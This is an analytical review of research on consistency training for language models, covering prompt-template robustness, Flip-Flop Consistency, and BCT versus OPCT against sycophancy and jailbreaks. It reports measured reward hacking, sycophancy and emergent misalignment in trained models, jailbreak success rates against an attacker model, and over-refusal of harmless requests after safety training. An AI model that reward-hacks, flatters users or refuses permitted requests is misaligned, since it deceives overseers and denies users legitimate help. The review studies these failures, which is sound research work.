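The probability that the selected answer is faulty is the average of η at the highest score. Higher top scores therefore raise this probability if η is increasing and lower it if η is decreasing.

The same argument applies to any yes-or-no property of an answer, including whether it adopts a given reading of the request. If answers that adopt reading A score higher, keeping the highest-scoring of several samples makes reading A more common. This is why keeping the most probable of three samples raised reading A's share from 70% to 97% in the table of targets.

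In the experiments, however, η was nearly flat for most combinations of method and fault, so selecting answers by score would make little difference. In one case, the rate of reward hacking varied only between 47% and 56% across ten bands of scores. Training with k = 1, which involves no selection, reduced reward hacking about as much as training with larger values of k, or more. With Self-Confidence, for example, the reduction was 17.1% for k = 1, 19.5% for k = 4 and 9.8% for k = 16.

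Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause may be distribution shift, meaning the labels as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. They define its size as the average of KL(Q ‖ P), where Q is the distribution of labels for a prompt and P is the distribution of the model's own answers.

They also found that the source of the labels mattered. Replacing half of the labels with those of another 8-billion-parameter model increased the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%. Using a stronger 70-billion-parameter model instead shrank the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. The two starting figures should be equal, since neither condition started with replaced labels, so differences of about five points may be noise, but the larger changes are less likely to be.

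Narrowing also counts as distribution shift under this definition. If the model gives A with probability 0.7 and every label uses A, KL(Q ‖ P) is log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits. The evidence for distribution shift therefore doesn't rule out that the models changed because the labels were less varied than the models' usual answers.

A control experiment, greedy self-training, leaves the same possibility open. The model always writes its most probable next token, and the trainer uses the single resulting answer as the label. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as the consistency methods did. Greedy self-training doesn't select among finished answers, but greedy decoding narrows the labels more than random sampling does.

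Sycophancy started at 78% and usually grew, but reward hacking started at 76% and usually shrank. Narrowing therefore does not simply favour the more common behaviour, which would have increased both. Africa and Mani suggest the difference arose because sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When they compared the labels of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, the divergence was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. A behaviour that always takes the same form may survive narrowing better than one with many forms, even if both are equally common overall.

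Greedy self-training lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, so Africa and Mani attribute the growth in sycophancy under other methods to selection and scoring. The evidence for this is weak. In direct comparisons, only Multi-View Consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than greedy self-training did. The two self-labelling methods with the largest average increases, Self-Refinement (7.8 points) and Self-Rewarding (6.0), don't choose among several sampled answers. Most of the methods also sampled at a temperature above zero, unlike the greedy control, as Africa and Mani acknowledge.

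### Narrow answers without consistency training

Language models can give a narrow range of answers even if nobody has trained them to be consistent. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used 30 open-ended requests, each in five wordings, and collected 20 answers to each of the 150 prompts from each of 42 models. Answers to the same wording had an average embedding similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for answers to an original prompt and its paraphrases, so rewording a request added little variety.

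Preference tuning could contribute to this narrowing. It trains a model on judgements of which answers people prefer, so it may favour whichever reading of a request satisfies more people. But the comparison covers finished models and doesn't separate the possible causes. The similarity scores also don't show whether answers use different readings, because a list of common side effects and a list of dangerous ones would share much of their subject and vocabulary.

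One search found no comparison of a model's answers to ambiguous requests before and after consistency training. The nearest case is in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, where a model answered "Yes" to every question, but the questions were not ambiguous.

A direct test could measure the quantities from the two-reading example. The researcher would sample perhaps 200 answers to each wording, classify each answer by its reading, and calculate the mutual information between wording and reading. If the mutual information fell from 0.067 bits to almost zero, the model would have stopped using the wording as a clue. The researcher should also record the total entropy of the readings, because a model can ignore the wording and still give both readings, and count how often the model asks what the user meant.

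### When the consistent answer is a question

Defenders of consistency training can reply that a model can give a stable answer without choosing one reading. It could respond to both ibuprofen prompts with "Do you mean the common side effects or the dangerous ones?" or list both kinds under separate headings. Either way, its responses would be the same for both wordings, so the invariance loss would be zero, and no user would get only the wrong list.

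This reply is correct about the objective, but wording can still help the model decide when to ask. Suppose an exactly right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one 0, and a clarifying question 0.65, because it takes the user's time. Asking everyone is worth 0.65 on average, the same as guessing from the wording. The model would do better to answer the "side effects" prompt directly, which is worth 0.70, and ask only about "risks", for an average of 0.675. If a question were worth more than 0.70, asking both users would be best, and treating the prompts alike would do no harm.

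The training also has to teach the model to ask for clarification. Flip-Flop Consistency can't do this in its published form, because it chooses from a fixed set of labels and "please clarify" is not one of them. If a method voted on free-form answers and the model asked for clarification 20% of the time, that response would usually be outvoted, and training would make it rarer. Rate matching avoids this because it compares how often a behaviour occurs, but it would still give both wordings the same rate.

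A trainer could instead write clarifying questions or two-part answers as the targets for ambiguous requests. The training data would also need similar but clear requests paired with direct answers, such as "Name three common side effects of ibuprofen." Otherwise the model might learn to ask a question every time, which would be just as consistent but much less useful.

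## What robustness gains have cost on benchmarks

Template spread, a common measure of sensitivity to wording, is the gap between a model's score with its best prompt template and its score with its worst. Training can shrink this gap by improving the model's answers to prompts it handles badly or by worsening its answers to prompts it handles well, and the spread alone doesn't show which happened. The table gives invented results for a yes-or-no test in which half the correct answers are "yes".

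| | Worst template | Mean | Best template | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
| Worst case improves | 70% | 75% | 80% | 10 points |
| Best case declines | 60% | 65% | 70% | 10 points |
| Model always answers "yes" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The model whose scores have the smallest spread across prompt wordings is useless, so a smaller spread means little unless the researcher also reports the best, mean and worst scores.

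The spread can also be small when individual answers change a lot. Suppose a model answers the first five of ten questions correctly with one template and the last five with another. Both templates score 50%, so the spread is zero, although the template decides whether each answer is right. Sadrieh measures this effect by finding the gap between the best and worst template for each question separately, then averaging these gaps into a local spread. The share of sensitivity that the ordinary spread misses is

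interaction share = 1 − (template spread) / (local spread)

In the example, the template spread is 0 and the local spread is 1, so the share is 100%. In Sadrieh's experiments, the share averaged 54% across four models and 11 test datasets.

### Four models trained on many templates

Sadrieh and Štefánik compared ways of training models to handle varied templates. They trained four models on 48 datasets for tasks such as question answering and summarisation, then tested them on 11 datasets for tasks not included in training. Their main score, Rouge-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order. The table gives the worst, mean and best scores across templates.

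| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.210 / 0.479 / 0.629 | 0.308 / 0.514 / 0.618 | 0.519 / 0.639 / 0.730 | 0.416 / 0.634 / 0.753 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.310 / 0.531 / 0.623 | 0.406 / 0.554 / 0.632 | 0.458 / 0.642 / 0.721 | 0.485 / 0.668 / 0.770 |
| One template per batch | 0.363 / 0.534 / 0.634 | 0.449 / 0.563 / 0.648 | 0.493 / 0.645 / 0.723 | 0.462 / 0.653 / 0.760 |
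| All templates in one batch | 0.379 / 0.524 / 0.608 | 0.452 / 0.556 / 0.627 | 0.464 / 0.648 / 0.726 | 0.467 / 0.655 / 0.758 |
| PPCL | 0.316 / 0.531 / 0.639 | 0.368 / 0.521 / 0.605 | 0.470 / 0.649 / 0.741 | 0.480 / 0.659 / 0.751 |
| CoIN | 0.302 / 0.511 / 0.613 | 0.392 / 0.529 / 0.607 | 0.530 / 0.643 / 0.720 | 0.480 / 0.673 / 0.774 |

On the two small models, training on several templates, with one template per batch, greatly raised the worst score without lowering the mean or the best. On Llama3.2-1B, the worst score rose from 0.210 to 0.363. This training also takes more steps, but the extra steps explain little of the gain. When Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the single-template version of this model for five passes through the data instead of one, its worst score reached only 0.242.

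Putting all templates of an example in one batch narrowed the small models' spread more than using one template per batch, but mainly by lowering the best score. The lower best score accounted for 0.026 of the 0.042 further reduction in spread on Llama3.2-1B, and 0.021 of the 0.024 on Qwen3-0.6B. Both models still had much higher worst scores than after single-template training, so the method looks harmful only when compared with one template per batch.

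On Llama3.1-8B, every method in the table raised the mean score slightly, but all except CoIN lowered the worst score, by between 0.026 and 0.061. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that several of these declines were statistically significant. They suggest that the model was already strong after single-template training, which left less room for improvement. The baseline's training template may also have happened to be a good one. In Sadrieh's thesis, Qwen3-8B's mean score differed by 8.4 points depending on whether training used the first or third template of each dataset.

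Sadrieh and Štefánik report that every method left a gap between the best and worst templates equal to 40–57% of performance. This range seems to describe averages over the four models. Averaging their scores that way gives a gap of 40% of the mean for training with all templates in one batch and 56% for the single-template baseline, so the top of the range apparently comes from the baseline. The methods that train on several templates have gaps between 40% and 47%. The gap can be smaller on individual models, such as 30% for CoIN on Llama3.1-8B.

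Worked examples in the prompt can sometimes replace this training. With four examples, the original Qwen3-8B had a mean score of 0.660, compared with 0.634 after single-template training and 0.673 after CoIN. The other three models scored lower with examples alone than after single-template training. Sadrieh and Štefánik took the examples from the test datasets, which favours prompting with examples, and the examples make every prompt longer.

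The results also depend on the scoring method. Sadrieh and Štefánik repeated the evaluation with rank accuracy, which checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the right answer from a given set. By this measure, putting all templates in one batch narrowed the gap between Qwen3-0.6B's best and worst templates from 10.3 points under single-template training to 8.0. Nearly all of the narrowing came from a 2.2-point drop in accuracy on the best template, while accuracy on the worst rose by 0.1 points.

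Training can improve one measure and worsen the other. On Llama3.1-8B, PPCL raised the worst template's rank accuracy from 45.8% to 48.7% but lowered its Rouge-L from 0.519 to 0.470. The model may have recognised the right option more often but still written its answer badly with some templates.

Sadrieh's thesis uses the same code, models and datasets, and most of its gradient measurements are the same, so it is not an independent check of these findings. It differs in training all methods mainly on templates that share a reference answer, and even this changed the ranking of the schedules. Shuffling all templates together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, while using one template per batch did best only on Llama3.2-1B. Both works support training on several templates, but the best way to arrange them is still uncertain.

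### Do templates pull the weights in different directions?

Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the weaker results of putting all templates in one batch to conflicting gradients. At intervals while training both Llama models, they computed a separate gradient for each template. Gradients from different templates pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54. But for 57% of the trainable weights in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs.

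These percentages make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a weight counts as in conflict even if only one template's sign differs from the rest. With five templates, close to the average in this training data, random signs would put 94% of the weights in conflict. If each template independently matched the prevailing sign 85% of the time, the figure would still be 56%.

Averaging the gradients also shrank the update by 18% to 20%, but this is largely the same finding in another form. If T gradients have equal length and each pair has cosine similarity c, then

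length of the average / length of one gradient = √[ (1 + (T − 1)c) / T ]

For T = 5 and c = 0.54, the ratio is 0.795, a loss of about 20%. The loss comes from cancellation where the templates disagree. The part they share remains, and a trainer who wants the model to ignore wording would presumably want to keep it. Using one template per batch doesn't remove the disagreement, because successive updates can still undo each other.

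Sadrieh's thesis tests the explanation more directly by changing how training resolves the conflicts. A method called Prompt-TIES discards the smallest fifth of the entries in each template's gradient. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the greater total support and averages only the entries that agree with it. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards entries at random.

On the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variation in scores between templates on the same question, among questions the model could answer with at least one template. Accuracy fell on Llama3.2-1B but not on Qwen3-0.6B. The ordinary template spread barely improved. On the larger models, which Sadrieh trained with low-rank adapters, the advantage disappeared, perhaps because updates to different adapters are hard to combine weight by weight.

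Less variation doesn't always mean better answers. Sadrieh inspected six questions on which Llama3.2-1B's answers had varied most after ordinary training on shuffled templates. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way with every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

### Why PPCL and CoIN did not carry over to new tasks

PPCL and CoIN add a consistency term to the ordinary loss, but they rarely did better than simply rearranging the training data. To find out why, Sadrieh and Štefánik checked whether each method had achieved what its loss was meant to do, on both familiar and new tasks.

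One evaluation of CoIN measured how much more similar a model's representations were for different wordings of one question than for different questions. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, this gap was between 0.74 and 0.79 for CoIN and at most 0.063 for any other method. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts answering, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models. On the Llama models, CoIN separated questions less well there than the best schedule without a consistency term.

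This may be because CoIN compares representations at the last token of the answer, when the model has already read the answer. The examples it trains the model to represent similarly share an answer, while those it trains the model to represent differently have different answers. The model can therefore lower the loss partly by representing the answer instead of the meaning of the prompt, which wouldn't help it choose an answer.

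Sadrieh therefore moved the loss to the last token of the prompt and retrained the two small models. The difference at that token rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen3-0.6B, so wordings of the same question moved closer together relative to other questions. But mean Rouge-L fell by 0.4 points out of 100 on Llama3.2-1B and by 4.4 on Qwen3-0.6B, while sensitivity to templates stayed the same or grew slightly. Aligning the representations of prompts can thus lower scores without improving robustness. The experiment doesn't show whether collapse caused the lower scores. The larger difference means that the models kept questions apart on average, but they could still have lost particular features.

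PPCL's term reduced the divergence between Llama3.2-1B's output distributions on familiar tasks, but not on new ones. On familiar tasks, the divergence was 0.109 after single-template training and 0.024 after PPCL. Training on several templates without the term lowered it to about 0.03, which left little for the term to improve. On new tasks and templates, the divergence was higher after PPCL (0.088) than after single-template training (0.070).

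Sadrieh and Štefánik also varied the strength of PPCL's consistency term on Qwen3-0.6B, which shows what happens when the pressure becomes too strong.

| Weight of the consistency term | Worst template | Mean | Best template | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.509 | 0.639 | 0.290 |
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.509 | 0.639 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.495 | 0.631 | 0.264 |
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.353 | 0.452 | 0.342 |

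As the consistency weight increases to 10, the spread across templates narrows with a small loss of accuracy. Between 1 and 10, the worst score rises by 0.008, but the best falls by 0.008 and the mean by 0.014, so the average loss is larger than the gain in the worst score. At 100, every score drops sharply and the spread widens, so too high a weight made the model both less accurate and more sensitive to the template. The scores alone can't show whether the model's representations collapsed or training became unstable.

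### Formatting changes and voting without labels

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) studied smaller changes to the prompt. They varied separators, capitalization, spacing and option numbering in 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they tested whether each remedy reduced the spread of results across ten formats, compared with the original model given two worked examples.

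Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy considerably, as expected, since it was the only method in the main comparison that learned from labelled training data. But it narrowed the spread significantly on only one model, widened it on another, and made no significant difference on six. When the training data came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the original models given two examples. Adding a consistency term like PPCL's gave worse results than fine-tuning alone, consistent with Sadrieh and Štefánik's findings.

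Batch Calibration, which needs no training, did better. It subtracts each option's average score over a batch of questions from the model's predictions to cancel any general preference for that option. It significantly narrowed the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them.

Batch Calibration works less well when one answer is correct much more often than the others, which a test with balanced answers would not show. The method subtracts each answer's average probability across a batch. If 90% of the questions should get the answer "yes", a high average for "yes" is correct, and subtracting it pushes the model towards "no". When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct 90% of the time, Batch Calibration's average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2. Fine-tuning's average rank stayed at 1.7, although its scores also fell.

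They also found that models were more sensitive to format when writing an answer than when scored on the probabilities they assigned to given options. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with given options. This fits the disagreement between Rouge-L and rank accuracy. A test with given options can therefore make a model look far more robust than its users will find it.

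Flip-Flop Consistency, which trains on majority votes instead of reference answers, has better reported results than PPCL or CoIN. Hejabi and colleagues found that as agreement between prompt variants rose, the mean F1 score rose by 8.94% and the variance across formats fell by 3.29%.

These averages could still hide a drop in the best score. If a model scored 50% and 90% with two templates before training and 78% and 80% after, the mean would rise from 70% to 79% and the variance would shrink, but the score with the better template would fall by 10 points.

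### Losses after BCT and an on-policy alternative

Larger losses have appeared in safety training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compared Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT) with their own method, On-Policy Consistency Training (OPCT). "On-policy" means that the model learns from answers it currently gives, whereas BCT uses answers recorded before training. OPCT works as follows:

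1. The model being trained writes an answer to the wrapped prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and calculates how probable it finds each token of that answer.
3. Training makes tokens less likely if the frozen copy finds them less probable than the trained model does.

For a token yₜ of the answer, the penalty is

δₜ = log p(trained model)( yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens ) − log p(frozen copy)( yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens )

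This quantity, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained model's distribution to the frozen copy's. The frozen copy prevents a constant answer from being the best solution, as the frozen targets do in Activation Consistency Training (ACT). The loss is zero only when the model gives answers to the wrapped prompt the same probabilities that the original model gave them for the clean prompt, so in principle the answers keep their variety. For sycophancy, Han and colleagues built the BCT targets from the single answer that the model wrote by always choosing the most probable token, which favours narrower answers. They didn't measure the variety of answers after either method.

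Averaged over three models, the share of questions on which the model gave the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with OPCT. These results don't show what happens when the user is right, because every suggestion in the training and test data was wrong. A model that had learned to reject whatever the user suggested would also do well. Chua and colleagues avoided this problem in their training data by choosing suggestions at random.

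Han and colleagues then measured general ability with three tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions, such as writing in capital letters). GPT OSS 20B lost the most. After BCT against sycophancy, its scores fell by 15 to 35 points across the three tests, while after OPCT they stayed within about 7 points of the original. After BCT against jailbreaks, it scored below 10% on all three, while OPCT preserved much more of its ability.

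A score below 10% on GPQA-Diamond is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer, for example by refusing or using the wrong format. Han and colleagues mention that BCT made this model refuse far more harmless requests, so it may have kept much of its knowledge despite the low score.

IFEval comes closer than MMLU to testing whether consistency training harms attention to detail. But the science and mathematics scores fell too, which suggests general damage rather than a specific loss of sensitivity to instructions.

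BCT also had harsher training settings in the jailbreak experiments, with a learning rate ten times OPCT's. Calculating from the 100 training prompts, batch sizes and numbers of passes, BCT made about 113 weight updates on GPT OSS 20B and OPCT made about 16, but OPCT made more updates than BCT on the two Qwen models. GPT OSS 20B was the model BCT damaged most, and BCT also trained it much harder than OPCT did, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage comes from learning on recorded answers.

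Faulty targets can damage a model too. In an earlier version of the sycophancy training data for GPT OSS 20B, some recorded answers were cut off at the length limit before the model finished reasoning. The software stored them as answers without reasoning, so BCT trained the model to skip its reasoning. Han and colleagues removed these examples, leaving 12,266 of 14,222 pairs. The losses of 15 to 35 points therefore seem to have another cause.

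OPCT has drawbacks too. In a third experiment, Han and colleagues trained models to mention relevant safety facts, such as the danger of giving whole cherry tomatoes to a toddler. After OPCT, Llama 3.1 8B's score on similar but harmless requests fell from 0.89 to 0.81 because it raised concerns or refused where it shouldn't have. OPCT is also slower than BCT because the model has to write new answers throughout training. Training three models against sycophancy took about 48 hours with OPCT, while six BCT runs took about 2.5 hours, including the time to record the answers.

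It is less clear how much more protection OPCT gives against jailbreaks than BCT. Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. Han and colleagues also trained an attacker to find new jailbreaks for each model, but they report BCT's result as an 87% defence rate in the abstract, an 87% attack success rate in the introduction, and an average attack success rate of 5% in the results. The last of these conflicting figures is the most plausible, because the results also give separate rates of 12% and 4% for the two Qwen models. OPCT's rates for those models were 0% and 1%, which would be a real but modest improvement.

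### What general scores miss

Irpan and colleagues found no such losses when they trained models against sycophancy with BCT or ACT. MMLU scores stayed about the same or rose after both methods. A rise doesn't necessarily mean that a model learned anything new, since practice with multiple-choice questions could also have helped. In contrast, Africa and Mani's deliberately faulty models scored little better than guessing on MMLU after training with their versions of the two methods. How much general ability a model loses therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the training settings.

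A steady MMLU score rules out severe general damage, but a loss that affects few prompts can easily go undetected, as in the example where a trainer wrongly paired 3% of them. The score also provides little evidence of how the model handles other threats. Training against one problem can make another worse, which is called negative transfer, and a trainer who tests only the original problem and general knowledge won't notice it.

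Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm under rejection. Its general scores barely moved, but its ClearHarm score rose from 0.49 to 0.87. This is probably an improvement, since the score more likely counts refusals, but it would be severe negative transfer if the score counts successful attacks. In either case, the general scores did not reflect a large change in how the model treats harmful requests.

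The same model's persona results are clearer evidence of negative transfer, but only when the facts about the persona came after the question. When the facts came first, performance improved.

The table sets the main gains beside the costs.

| Study | Method and model | Gain | Cost | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | One template per batch, Llama3.2-1B | Worst Rouge-L rose from 0.210 to 0.363 | None in the mean or best score | Long answers |
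| Sadrieh and Štefánik | All templates in one batch, Llama3.1-8B | Mean Rouge-L rose from 0.639 to 0.648 | Worst score fell from 0.519 to 0.464 | Long answers |
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | PPCL, Qwen3-0.6B | Worst Rouge-L rose from 0.308 to 0.368 | Best score fell from 0.618 to 0.605 | Long answers |
| Sadrieh | CoIN with the loss at the end of the prompt, Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts grouped by question, but no gain in robustness | Mean Rouge-L fell by 4.4 points | Long answers |
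| Seleznyov and colleagues | Fine-tuning on varied formats, eight models | Higher accuracy; smaller spread on one model | Larger spread on one model | Reworded instructions |
| Hejabi and colleagues | Flip-Flop Consistency, a 3-billion-parameter model | Agreement rose by 11.62% and mean F1 by 8.94% | None in the averages | Calibration, declining to choose |
| Irpan and colleagues | BCT against sycophancy, Gemma 3 4B | Sycophancy avoided in 74% of cases, up from 62% | No fall in MMLU | Tasks that depend on exact wording |
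| Irpan and colleagues | BCT against jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful attacks fell from 57.5% to 5.7% | Harmless requests answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5% | Whether answers followed detailed instructions |
| Han and colleagues | BCT against sycophancy, GPT OSS 20B | Sycophancy fell from 15.4% to 11.2% (average of three models) | General scores fell by 15 to 35 points | Correct suggestions from users, code, long texts |
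| Han and colleagues | OPCT against sycophancy, GPT OSS 20B | Sycophancy fell from 15.4% to 8.1% (average of three models) | General scores within about 7 points of the original | Correct suggestions from users, code, long texts |

### What a harmonic mean conceals

Trainers usually choose among several versions of a model, and the rule they use can hide a loss in performance. Sadrieh kept the versions with the best average performance, which gives the worst template no special weight. In their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the share of attacks that fail and the share of harmless requests answered. This mean is low if either share is low, so it excludes a model that refuses everything. But very different models can get the same score. BCT on Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 94.3% of attacks and answered 75.5% of harmless requests, for a score of 83.9. A model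 at 83.9% on both would get the same score, and so would a model with BCT's two percentages exchanged, although it would let through about four times as many attacks as BCT did.

The rule also weights safety against helpfulness, and the weighting changes with the model's scores. For small changes, one extra point of S raises the combined score as much as (H/S)² extra points of H. Before training, Gemini had S = 42.5% and H = 93.8%, so one point of safety counted as much as about 4.9 points of helpfulness. A version that stopped 10 more of every hundred attacks but refused 20 more of every hundred harmless requests would have scored 61.4 instead of 58.5. Few developers would deliberately choose that weighting, which follows only from the model's starting scores.

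A trainer could instead set a minimum for helpfulness and choose the safest version that meets it. If the minimum were answering 88% of harmless requests, only the ACT version would qualify among the three trained versions of Gemini that Irpan and colleagues compared. It answered 88.3%, though its harmonic mean of 72.8 was the lowest of the three.
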